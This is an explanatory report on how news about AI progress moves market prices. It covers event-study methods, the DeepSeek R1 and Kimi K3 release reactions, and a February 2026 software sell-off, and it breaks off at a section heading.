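# How far news about the pace of AI progress moves market prices

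## How expectations about AI get into prices, and how a reaction is measured

The prices of shares, bonds and commodities depend on what buyers and sellers expect to happen. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of those expectations have been about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) models improve, what they cost to run and how widely people use them. Progress news is public information that changes these expectations, such as a new model, a price cut or a survey of how many companies use AI. Several times in 2025 and 2026, such news came shortly before very large price moves. The best known is the 17% fall in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

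Economists can study these moves to learn what investors believe about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) starts from the premise that investors who take a transformation of living standards seriously will act on that belief, so it should show up in long-term prices, even those of assets with no direct link to AI. Inferring a belief from a price is hard, though, because it requires an account of how expectations enter prices and an estimate of how far the price would have moved anyway.

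### What a bond or a share is worth

A dollar today is worth more than a dollar next year because it can earn interest. At an interest rate of 5%, $100 due in one year is worth $100/1.05 = $95.24 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth $61.39. Economists call these amounts present values and the 5% the discount rate. The price of an asset is the sum of the present values of all the payments investors expect from it.

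A government bond is the easy case, because the borrower fixes the payments in advance. A bond that makes a single payment of $100 in ten years and costs $67.56 earns its buyer 4% a year. That annual return is the bond's yield. If the price rises to $68.21, the yield falls to 3.9%. So a drop in yield of ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) means a rise of about 1% in this bond's price. For a similar bond that pays out in thirty years, the same drop would mean a rise of nearly 3%.

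A share comes with no fixed payments. Its owner receives whatever the company pays out for as long as the company lasts. Suppose the payout grows at a constant rate g forever, and investors want a return of r a year. Each year's payment then has a present value equal to the previous year's multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r), and the endless series adds up to a short formula:

P = D / (r − g)

Here P is the share price and D is next year's payout. With r at 9% and g at 6%, the price is 1/0.03, or 33.3 times the payout. Now suppose investors read some news and lower their growth forecast to 5.4%. The price becomes 1/0.036, or 27.8 times the payout. The company's market value (the share price times the number of shares) has fallen by 17%, even though investors still expect the same payout next year and brisk growth after that. Since no one can forecast a company's growth in the 2040s to within 0.6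 of a percentage point, sensible investors could make that revision overnight on fairly weak evidence.

The effect is so strong because r − g is small, and it is smallest for companies that investors expect to grow fast. For a company growing at 2%, the same cut of 0.6 points lowers the price by only 8%. With a discount rate of 9% and growth of 6%, about three quarters of the share's value comes from payments more than ten years away. News about where AI is heading in the long run can therefore move a price today even if it changes nothing about this year's sales.

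The formula is crude because no company grows at 6% forever, and the price approaches infinity as g approaches r. Analysts therefore usually assume some years of fast growth and a slower rate afterwards. A more important limitation for interpreting market moves is that an observer cannot tell from the price alone why it fell. The price would also fall by 17% if growth stayed at 6% and the discount rate rose from 9% to 9.6%, or if every payout shrank by 17%.

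Andrews and Farboodi express this generally as V = E[M × Y], where V is the price of a future payment, Y is the payment, M is the discount factor (what a dollar at that later date is worth today) and E means the average over everything that might happen. News about AI can change Y, M or both, so a move in a share price mixes the two. They study government bonds because, when a bond is certain to pay one dollar, Y is 1 and only M can change. Inflation can still erode the value of that dollar, but bond prices isolate M much better than share prices do.

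AI news can also change which companies receive future payments without changing the total. If a cheap model does the work of an expensive one, the seller of the expensive model loses revenue and its customers save the difference in price. The seller's shares fall, its customers' shares rise a little, and an index of the whole market may hardly move.

### Where the news can land

Progress news has a plausible route to each of the main kinds of asset, and most of the routes can run in either direction:

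- Chipmakers gain if faster progress means more demand for computing, and lose if new models need fewer chips, unless the lower cost brings in enough new users to make up for it.
- Software companies lose if customers can have an AI system do the work of a product they now rent, and gain if AI makes their own products cheaper to build or easier to sell.
- Government bonds respond to changes in expected growth, saving and tax revenue. The investment firm PIMCO suggests that households worried about their jobs may save more and buy safe bonds, and that faster growth may improve public finances, although standard theory also has growth pushing yields up.
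- Company debt pays the lender a fixed sum at best, so lenders care mostly about whether AI revenue will cover the loans behind new data centres, or whether AI will ruin an older borrower. Their worry appears in the credit spread, the extra yield over a government bond of the same length.
- Commodities such as natural gas and copper follow forecasts of how many data centres companies will build and power.

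### Only the surprise moves the price

Investors trade on their expectations of an event before it happens. For example, shares in a company about to release a new AI model might be worth 120 each if the model succeeds and 100 if it fails. If investors think success is 80% likely, the share price before the release is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 100 = 116, leaving aside any reward for bearing risk. Success then raises the price to 120, a gain of 3.4%, while failure lowers it to 100, a loss of 13.8%.

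A small price rise after a very successful release is a poor measure of how much the release matters, because investors had already paid for most of its value. The price can even fall after the release of a model better than every earlier one, if investors had hoped for more. PIMCO says of actual releases that investors price in their expectations ahead of time, and that the move on the day reflects how far the model beat or missed them. When investors think a company is very likely to succeed, rational pricing produces small gains on good news and large losses on bad news, so this pattern is not by itself a sign of panic.

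Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies*, reverse this calculation to find an event's full effect from the price change. They divide the change by (1 − p), where p is the probability that investors gave the event beforehand. In the example, a rise of 4 divided by 0.2 gives 20, the gap between success and failure. A wrong estimate of p can greatly change the result. An observer who guessed 50% would get 8, and one who guessed 95% would get 80.

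For elections, Snowberg and colleagues could take p from betting prices. Such a good source is rarely available for AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. They check whether its median date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release, and count a move to an earlier date as good news about the pace of progress. Metaculus is not a betting market, and they expect its forecasts to change more slowly than prices do. It is a rough measure of surprise, but better than judging whether the news was good after seeing how prices moved.

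### The event study

The standard method for measuring a reaction is the event study, which compares the price change around dated news with the change one would have expected without it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the usual recipe. The central quantity is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (a + b × market return)

R is the share's actual return on the day, which is its percentage change in price plus any payout. The part in brackets is the return predicted from the market's move. Researchers estimate a and b by fitting a straight line to the share's past daily returns against those of a broad index. The slope b is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and a is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. If a is 0.05% and b is 1.5, then on a day when the market falls 2% and the share falls 10%, the predicted return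 is 0.05 − 3, or −2.95%, and the abnormal return is −7.05%.

The line should be fitted on days before the event, so that the event doesn't affect the benchmark. The researcher then chooses an event window, the days over which to add up abnormal returns. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies the method to 29 releases of frontier models, fitting the line on the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each release. It reports three windows: the day before the release through the day after, the release day and the next day, and the release day through the fifth day after.

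MacKinlay's example shows the method working under good conditions. He took 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large US companies between 1989 and 1993 and sorted them by whether earnings beat, matched or missed analysts' forecasts. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.97% for good news, −0.68% for bad news and close to zero for results in line with forecasts. The good-news shares had gained a total of 2.2% by the day after the announcement, but nearly half of that, 1.0%, came in the twenty trading days before the announcement.

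News of AI releases also leaks. Andrews and Farboodi note that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. They therefore begin their preferred window 30 trading days, or about six weeks, before each release. The window would still miss information that got out earlier, which would make the measured effect too small.

Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, define the event date as the day investors first learn the news, and advise keeping the window as short as possible. Each extra day adds unrelated price movement and raises the chance of a confounding event, which is other news in the window that could have caused the same move. In MacKinlay's calculations, a study of 50 companies with a true effect of 1% has a 94% chance of detecting the effect with daily returns, 35%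 with weekly returns and 12% with monthly returns.

Snowberg and colleagues use the 2004 US presidential election to show how much an estimated market reaction can depend on the researcher's choices. By matching half-hourly changes in betting odds to changes in share prices, they estimate that a victory for Bush over Kerry raised the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, by 2.1%. A researcher without the betting odds would have to choose a start time and an end time, and guess Bush's chances. Three natural start times, three natural end times and three such guesses give 27 estimates, which range from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one of them is 2.1%. For the 2006 congressional elections, one window suggests that the change of party in the House of Representatives lowered the index by over 2%, while a window long enough to include the resignation of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, suggests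 that it raised the index by over 2%. The betting odds indicate that investors were indifferent to the change.

Model releases pose an extra difficulty because they now come close together. Andrews and Farboodi count 30 release dates at four companies between November 2022 and December 2025, 16 of them in 2025, so a day may fall just after one release and just before another. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) handles the overlap with a regression that splits each day's price change among all the releases near that day. Andrews and Farboodi use the same approach but concede that it fully removes the problem only if every release has the same effect, which is hard to believe.

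To judge whether the result could be luck, they repeat the whole calculation 5,000 times, each time with a new set of random "placebo" dates that has as many dates in each year as there were real releases. If the real dates show a larger move than nearly all of the random sets, chance is a poor explanation. The test assumes that release dates are as good as random within a year. It would mislead if, for instance, companies tended to release models when yields were falling for other reasons.

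### Why one event cannot prove a cause

Most famous AI episodes are single events, and the method is weak for single events. Suppose a piece of news moves one share by 2%, and the share's unexplained daily moves also have a standard deviation (a measure of their usual size) of 2%. By MacKinlay's figures, a conventional test would detect the effect only 17% of the time. With 20 such shares or events, the chance rises to 99%. If the unexplained moves are twice as large, the chance for a single event drops to 8%. A flat price after one model release is therefore almost no evidence that investors ignored it.

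Any reasonable test would rule out everyday noise as the explanation for a 17% fall in a day, but it would not show what caused the fall. In a study of many events, unrelated news pushes prices up on some dates and down on others, so its effects tend to cancel out. That cannot happen in a study of a single event. Lawyers know this problem well because courts use event studies to set damages in fraud cases. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* warns that when a company discloses several things at once, the method can do little to separate their effects.

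Brav and Heaton add, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, that the effects detected in single companies are biased upwards. Only large moves pass the test, and a move is more likely to be large when other news happened to push the price the same way. The best-known AI cases surely have a similar bias, since people remember them because prices moved. Days when equally striking news came out and prices didn't move aren't named or written about, so a list of famous falls will overstate the typical reaction.

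Some evidence can still strengthen the case that the news caused a price move, such as the move starting within minutes of the news, or shares in the most exposed companies falling furthest while others hold steady. The second pattern is not conclusive, because other news could produce it too. For example, a new export rule on chips announced the same morning would affect much the same companies.

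### Percentages and dollars

Headlines usually give losses in dollars, which is misleading for companies this large. Nvidia's market value was close to $6 trillion in early October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). At that value, a 1% move, which is unremarkable for the share on any given day, is about $60 billion.

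The following month's moves were far larger in dollars, but news about AI progress did not cause them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, and the company lost about $800 billion in market value in a week, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the shares rose 31% that day, according to Hong (2026) in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. THISDAYLIVE's *Nvidia Stocks Surge over 30%, Gains Record $952bn* (2026) put the gain at a record $952 billion. In percentage terms, it was the stock's third-best day since at least 1999, according to Phillips (2026) in *Nvidia Just Had Its Best Day Since 2003 on Jensen Huang's Return*. Dollar records mostly reflect how big the company was when the news arrived. A gain of $952 billion at 31% implies that Nvidia was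 worth roughly $3.1 trillion the evening before, and the same percentage rise in early October would have added almost $1.9 trillion.

A company's size can also distort an event study, because a large company's own jump moves the index it is compared with. CNA's *Wall Street jumps back as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology shares, had their biggest daily gains since April 2025 on the day of Huang's return. Part of that gain came from Nvidia's own shares. If one company makes up 8% of an index and jumps 30% while every other share stays flat, the index rises 2.4%. With b at 1.5, the formula would then subtract 3.6 points of the company's own jump as if they came from the market. For the largest AI companies, the abnormal return is more accurate when the researcher uses an index that leaves the company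 out.

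## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3: two Chinese model releases

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It roughly matched o1 on standard tests of mathematics and science. US markets were closed on the day of the release, a Monday, and there was little reaction when trading resumed on Tuesday. Share prices in general rose over the week.

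*DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (Vishnoi and Hsu, 2025) reported that talk about how cheap the model was kept growing over the weekend. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's phone app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The selling reached Tokyo before New York opened on Monday. SoftBank, a leader of a newly announced $500 billion plan for American AI data centres, and the chip-equipment company Advantest each lost more than 8% there, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025).

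In New York, Nvidia closed at $118.42, down $24.20 or 17.0%, according to *Stock Market Update* (2025). *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reported that the fall removed $589 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. In percentage terms, FSInsight's *Can Nvidia Recover From Last Week?* (2025) ranks it as only the ninth-worst day in the share's history.

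### Why a cheap model could be bad news for Nvidia

Companies that use models usually pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, an early version of o1, or about 27 times as much. Because R1's weights were public, any company that rented chips could also sell access to it, so competition would keep the price close to the cost of running the model.

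The training cost also looked low. DeepSeek reported spending $5.576 million on computing for V3, the base model it developed into R1. Taboga compares this with estimates from Stanford's AI Index of about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

Large technology companies were planning to spend heavily on data centres because they expected the best models to need enormous amounts of computing. If DeepSeek could get nearly the same results with a small fraction of that computing, those plans were too big, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips than analysts had forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* repeats an economist's comment to Reuters that R1 could reduce demand for chips and the need for new power plants and large data centres.

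The share could fall 17% even if investors believed only a little of this. In the growth formula from the previous section, lowering expected long-run growth from 6% to 5.4% is enough to produce that fall. *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (Axios, 2025) similarly notes that small changes to the growth and discount rates in a valuation model of Nvidia can easily take a trillion dollars off the result.

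The gains and losses that day fit the argument about chips quite well. An index of semiconductor shares fell 9.2%. Broadcom, which designs AI chips, and Oracle, which rents out computing, each lost more than 10%, and power companies that hoped to supply data centres also fell. But six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose, and a version of the index that weights every company equally gained 0.1%. Apple rose about 3% and Meta 1.9%, according to *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025). The ten-year US government bond yield fell by ten basis points, but one day cannot show whether open-weight releases usually move yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* examines that question.

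*Reverse stress testing the DeepSeek shock* (Serfaty, 2025) used four statistical models of how US shares move together, based on data up to the Friday before, to estimate how far the S&P 500 would fall given Nvidia's 16.97% loss. All four predicted a bigger fall than the actual 1.46%, partly because Nvidia and software shares had tended to rise and fall together. One model predicted that the software industry would take 0.41 percentage points off the index, but it had almost no effect. Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow, which might benefit from cheaper AI in their products, did well, so investors were not simply selling everything they associated with AI.

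*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) tests this on a broad sample of US companies. It leaves out AI developers and their hardware suppliers, and splits the rest by how often they had talked about generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. From 21 to 28 January, the companies that had talked about it more did 1.2% better than the others, after adjusting for the market and two other common influences on returns. That comes to about $200 billion for the 733 companies concerned. The developers and hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Zhao found no effect when repeating the comparison for the six trading days before the release, or when sorting companies by how much they talked about tariffs instead.

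A gain of $200 billion for users of AI is about a third of Nvidia's one-day loss. The two figures cover different periods, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but they make it likely that investors expected some of the money to move from sellers of AI to its buyers.

### Doubts about the $5.576 million

Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* explains the calculation behind the figure. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips for about two months, or roughly 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $5.6 million.

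The number is the rental cost of one training run. It leaves out researchers' salaries, earlier research, the smaller experiments that DeepSeek used to choose the design, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. The computing for the reinforcement-learning stage of that extra training, in which the model learns by trial and error, cost about $294,000, according to a later peer-reviewed account.

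Much of the saving may still have been real. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta needed about 30.8 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3 model, 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported, and Meta's chips were more powerful. That comparison doesn't depend on a rental price, but it does depend on DeepSeek having counted its hours honestly.

Some people in the industry doubted DeepSeek's training figure. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, believed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's more powerful Hopper chips and could not admit it because of US export controls. Elon Musk agreed. The training figure could be accurate even if they were right, since a company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them. But their claim, if true, would weaken the case for selling Nvidia shares, because a company that needs 50,000 chips to work out how to train a model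 cheaply is still a large buyer of chips.

Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, also reports signs that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's o1. If so, OpenAI had paid for part of the work, and R1's low cost would be a better guide to the cost of catching up than to the cost of building the next frontier model.

Taboga concludes that DeepSeek's figures were mostly self-reported and that later analyses raised doubts about them. The cost of running R1 was easier to check because outsiders could download the model and run it, so the low token price is stronger evidence than the training cost, though the training cost got much of the attention.

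### Nvidia's abnormal return

The whole market fell on 27 January, so some of Nvidia's loss might have happened without any news about chips. The abnormal return excludes that part, which is estimated using b, the share's usual sensitivity to the market. The Henry Fund (2025), a student-run fund at the University of Iowa, puts b at 1.93 in its report on Nvidia.

Nvidia's return was −24.20/142.62, or −16.97%, while the S&P 500 fell 1.46%. With a set to zero for simplicity, the predicted return was 1.93 × −1.46%, or about −2.8%. The abnormal return was therefore −16.97% + 2.8%, or about −14.2%. Nvidia was worth about $3.47 trillion at the previous close, so the abnormal return accounts for roughly $490 billion of the $589 billion loss in market value.

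The result depends on the choice of market index. Nvidia made up nearly 6% of the S&P 500 (Choe and Parvini, 2025, *Nvidia faces a reckoning as Chinese upstart raises questions*), so its 17% fall took about 1.0 percentage point off the index, which leaves the other companies down only about 0.5%. An alternative is the Nasdaq 100, which contains more technology shares. Infront Analytics' *Levered/Unlevered Beta of NVIDIA Corp* gives values of b against that index between 1.80 and 2.22, depending on how many years of data are used. The table uses the two-year value of 2.02.

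| Benchmark | Its move | b | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.46% | 1.93 | −2.8% | −14.2% |
| S&P 500 without Nvidia | −0.5% | 1.93 | −0.9% | −16.1% |
| S&P 500, equal weights | +0.1% | 1.93 | +0.2% | −17.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | 2.02 | −6.1% | −10.9% |

The middle two rows are rough, because b should be estimated separately for each index. The Henry Fund's report also dates from after the fall, so its value of b may partly reflect the fall. The Nasdaq figure is probably too small, because that index contains Nvidia and other chip companies that fell for the same reason. Between 14% and 17% seems the fairest estimate of the part of that day's fall that was specific to Nvidia.

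### Why it took a week

DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in late December and R1's price and test scores on 20 January, and these figures had not changed by 27 January. In the simplest theory of markets, prices adjust to public information within minutes.

Investors may have reacted late because they at first lacked a reason to believe the figures. On 20 January, the main evidence that R1 matched o1 was DeepSeek's own claim. By the next weekend, outsiders had published their own analyses, and more than a million people had downloaded the app. Taboga dates the price reaction to after these analyses and adoption figures had circulated. Suppose the claims, if true, would make Nvidia worth 20% less. An investor who gives them a 10% chance of being true should value the share at 98 instead of 100. If the probability later rises to 80%, the value drops to 84, a further fall of 14%. A long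 delay followed by a large fall can therefore be rational.

But confidence in a model usually builds over several days of testing, so prices should have fallen over several days too. Investors are unlikely to have learned enough about R1's quality between Friday evening and Monday morning to explain almost the whole move. Public attention is a better explanation for the timing. Zhao reports that US Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day of release, rose through the week and peaked on 28 January. Fund managers who had ignored the technical report were likely to notice the most downloaded app in the country, and those who had read the report now had to consider what everyone else would do.

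Researchers chose some of the dates in the literature partly by looking at prices, so those dates can't be independent evidence that releases move prices. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) places the peak of public attention on 27 January, based on app rankings, press coverage and the market reaction. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* lists R1 twice among its model releases, once on 20 January and once on 27 January as the day of "market recognition".

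Attention explains when the fall came, but not whether it was too large, since investors who notice old news late may still react to it correctly. Nvidia rose nearly 9% the next day and made back a little under half of its loss, which suggests some overreaction. But Zhao finds that the companies expected to gain from cheap AI kept outperforming for up to a month, which would be unlikely if their gains had come from passing enthusiasm. Zhao accepts that returns alone cannot rule out hype, and so also looks at what companies did. Those that had talked more about generative AI were more likely to describe plans to use open models afterwards and to include DeepSeek's models in code they published.

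Understanding AI rejects the DeepSeek explanation altogether, partly because of the delay. It suggests that traders had heard about Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which he announced later that day. Shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12%, and there was no second sell-off after the announcement, as if prices already reflected it. The article says it can't prove this.

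The tariff theory doesn't easily explain how other shares moved. Apple also depends on TSMC for its chips, but its shares rose. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival and another TSMC customer, fell only 6%, while some American power companies fell by more than 20%. A tariff might slow the building of data centres a little, but that effect seems too small to explain the power companies' losses. Investors' doubts that the tariffs would happen could also explain the lack of a second sell-off.

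Other news could also have made investors generally nervous. On Sunday Trump threatened Colombia with tariffs, then reached a deal. The US central bank was about to decide on interest rates, and companies making up around 40% of the S&P 500 by value were due to report earnings that week. But none of this explains why investors would sell Nvidia and buy Apple. News about DeepSeek is still by far the best explanation for most of the fall, which happened when it did because that was when the news got public attention.

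### Does cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

Several analysts said on the day or soon after that the case for selling Nvidia wrongly assumed people would want about the same amount of AI whatever it cost. Nusca cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that when technology makes the use of a resource more efficient, people often use more of it in total. Many large organisations had held back from AI because it cost too much to run. With cheap models they could use it for many more tasks, so total demand for chips might rise even though each task needed less computing.

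Whether it does rise depends on how strongly use responds to price. Let c be the computing needed for one token, and suppose that the price of a token falls in line with c. If the number of tokens people use is proportional to c^(−e), where e measures the strength of the response, then

total computing = c × c^(−e) = c^(1 − e)

When c falls, total computing rises if e is greater than 1 and falls if e is less than 1. If c drops to a tenth of its old level and e is 1.5, people use about 32 times as many tokens and need about 3.2 times as much computing. If e is 0.5, they use only about 3.2 times as many tokens and need over two thirds less computing.

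Nobody knew e in January 2025. Understanding AI argued that it was high, because demand for computing had grown enormously over sixty years of falling prices. Reasoning models strengthened the case because they give better answers when they write more intermediate steps, so a user who pays less per token has a reason to buy more tokens for the same question. Analysts at the broker Bernstein argued that even if DeepSeek had cut the cost of a given level of performance tenfold, the saving would offset roughly one year's growth in the cost of the newest models, which was already rising about tenfold a year. They expected new demand to absorb any computing capacity that was freed up.

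Morningstar analyst Brian Colello doubted that the big cloud companies would pause their plans, and kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. The stock was about 10% above that estimate on Friday and about 9% below it on Monday evening.

Nvidia's share of chip sales could still shrink in a growing market if cheap models shifted spending from training models to running them. Nusca points out that Nvidia's lead was greatest in chips for training large models and smaller in chips for running them. AMD, Google and Amazon all had their own chips for running models.

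Demand grew very fast over the next eighteen months. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes users' requests to different AI models, handled about 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release, by Taboga's estimates, and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but their volume still rose almost fortyfold. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, whose budgets investors had expected to shrink, were on course to invest about $475 billion in 2026, according to estimates that Insurance Journal (2026) cited that January.

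Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures show no collapse in chip sales, which some had feared efficient models would cause. But they don't prove that cheaper tokens caused the growth, since models also became much more capable over the same period and began to do long tasks on their own, which uses many tokens. Chip sales might have grown even faster if models had stayed expensive to run. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and part of its growth may reflect its own popularity.

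Nvidia's share price took longer to recover than the first day's rebound suggested. It was $101 when the Henry Fund wrote its report in spring 2025, lower than at the close on the day of the DeepSeek fall. By late January 2026 it was 58% above that close, or about $187, which was 31% more than before the fall. At Davos that month, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said there had been a "massive overreaction".

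He may be right, but the recovery is weak evidence for it, because the price by then also reflected a year of other news. A fall of 17% is also about right if investors suddenly see a one-in-three chance that a company will lose half its value. Two times out of three, the loss never happens and the fall looks like an overreaction afterwards.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights. This model too was close to the frontier. It ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This time share prices moved almost at once. Investors had already seen the DeepSeek episode, and Artificial Analysis published its independent results within a day.

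Taboga's paper compares the two cases. The returns below run from the last close before the reaction to the close at its end, one trading day later for R1 and two for K3.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Closing prices compared | 24 and 27 January | 15 and 17 July |
| Price per million tokens, input/output | $0.55/$2.19 | $3/$15 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
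| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |

The broad US indices fell by almost exactly the same amount after both releases, but different companies had the largest losses. In July, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that compete directly with Moonshot, fell the most.

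Taboga explains the difference by what investors learned from each release. R1 suggested that a given amount of AI needed less computing, which threatened the companies that sell computing. K3 showed that one more competitor could sell nearly the best AI at nearly the usual price. It had no comparable claim of cheap training, and it sold for much more than R1 had. K3's list price was a little over half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $5 and $30 per million tokens, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on the same tests. Running the whole Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 cost 29% less, but it was also less than half as fast.

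A new competitor of that kind also needs chips. Within days of the release, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. K3 was a serious problem for Zhipu, though, because it replaced Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the highest-scoring open-weight model. GLM-5.2 was still much cheaper, at $712 for the same set of tests.

Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop open-weight models, but their shares barely fell or rose. Taboga attributes this to other things they have that make a model valuable, such as cloud services, phones and hundreds of millions of customers. Businesses that pay for AI usually buy a whole service, including software tools, reliable computing and a contract with a provider they can hold responsible. Competitors can't get these from a model's published weights. Companies that mainly sell access to a model are therefore the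 most exposed when a better one appears.

The evidence for this account is weaker than it looks in the table. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had publicly traded shares in January 2025, so we can't know whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. Alphabet and Meta, which have many other assets, fell further than Nvidia in July. Futures contracts that track the expected value of OpenAI and Anthropic lost 5.0% and 1.8%, but they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few small trades may move the price.

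Taboga also warns that these are unadjusted returns, not estimates of what the releases caused. Both windows were during an earnings season. In July, investors were already marking down chip shares for other reasons, and the war between the US and Iran had flared up again. The falls are not an upper bound on the releases' effect either, since some of the other news may have pushed prices up and hidden part of it.

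The S&P 500 fell 1.5% both times, probably by coincidence. In January 2025, Nvidia accounted for about 1.0 of the 1.5 percentage points. In July 2026, even if Nvidia made up 8% of the index, its 4.6% fall accounted for less than 0.4 points, so most of the decline came from other companies. One would expect war news or disappointing earnings to cause a broad decline like that.

With b at 1.93 as before, a 1.5% fall in the S&P 500 predicts a 2.9% fall in Nvidia's shares, which leaves an abnormal return of −1.7%. Measured against the Nasdaq 100 with b at 2.02, the abnormal return is +1.7%. These values of b were more than a year old by then, but both estimates are so close to zero that K3 may have had no effect on Nvidia. The market's fall explains much less of Zhipu's 35% loss. Even if Zhipu's shares usually moved twice as much as the world market, which fell 1.7%, about 32 points of the loss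 would remain unexplained.

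## The fall in software shares after Anthropic's office plug-ins, February 2026

In February 2026, shares in companies that sell ordinary business software and data fell most, whereas Kimi K3 mainly hurt other sellers of AI models five months later. Most reports attributed the February fall to a small set of add-ons for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office assistant.

Anthropic released Cowork in January. It is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using files and other software. The user gives it access to a folder and assigns a job, such as drafting a report or compiling a spreadsheet. On Friday 30 January the company added plug-ins, which are bundles of instructions and data connections for a particular kind of work. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists 11, including ones for sales, finance, marketing and customer support. The legal plug-in reviews documents,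 flags risks and tracks compliance.

### The week of the sell-off

Software shares were already falling that Friday and fell again on Monday, but the heavy selling began on Tuesday 3 February. Reinicke, Easton and Ren report in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market* that it started in London before US markets opened. RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, was among the first to drop.

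RELX fell 14%, the Dutch legal publisher Wolters Kluwer about 13%, and LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, 19.7%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). The same report says Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Westlaw legal database, fell nearly 18%, but that seems to be an intraday figure. About 16% is the better figure, since latestnewstodays' *Stocks and bitcoin sink as investors dump software company shares* gives 16% and Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, gives more than 15%. The S&P 500 fell only 0.84%, so even if Thomson Reuters shares usually moved twice as much as that index, the market would explain less than two percentage points of the loss.

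The selling spread to other software companies and to investment firms that lend to them. The S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4% on Tuesday and another 0.73% on Wednesday, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*. It fell a further 4.6% on Thursday, the Reuters journalists Singh and Ahmed reported. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, that day, and shares in the financial-data company FactSet then fell 10%, according to *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026).

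Software shares rebounded on Friday, but Bloomberg (2026) still counted a 20% loss for Thomson Reuters over the week, its steepest ever.

### From $285 billion to $2 trillion

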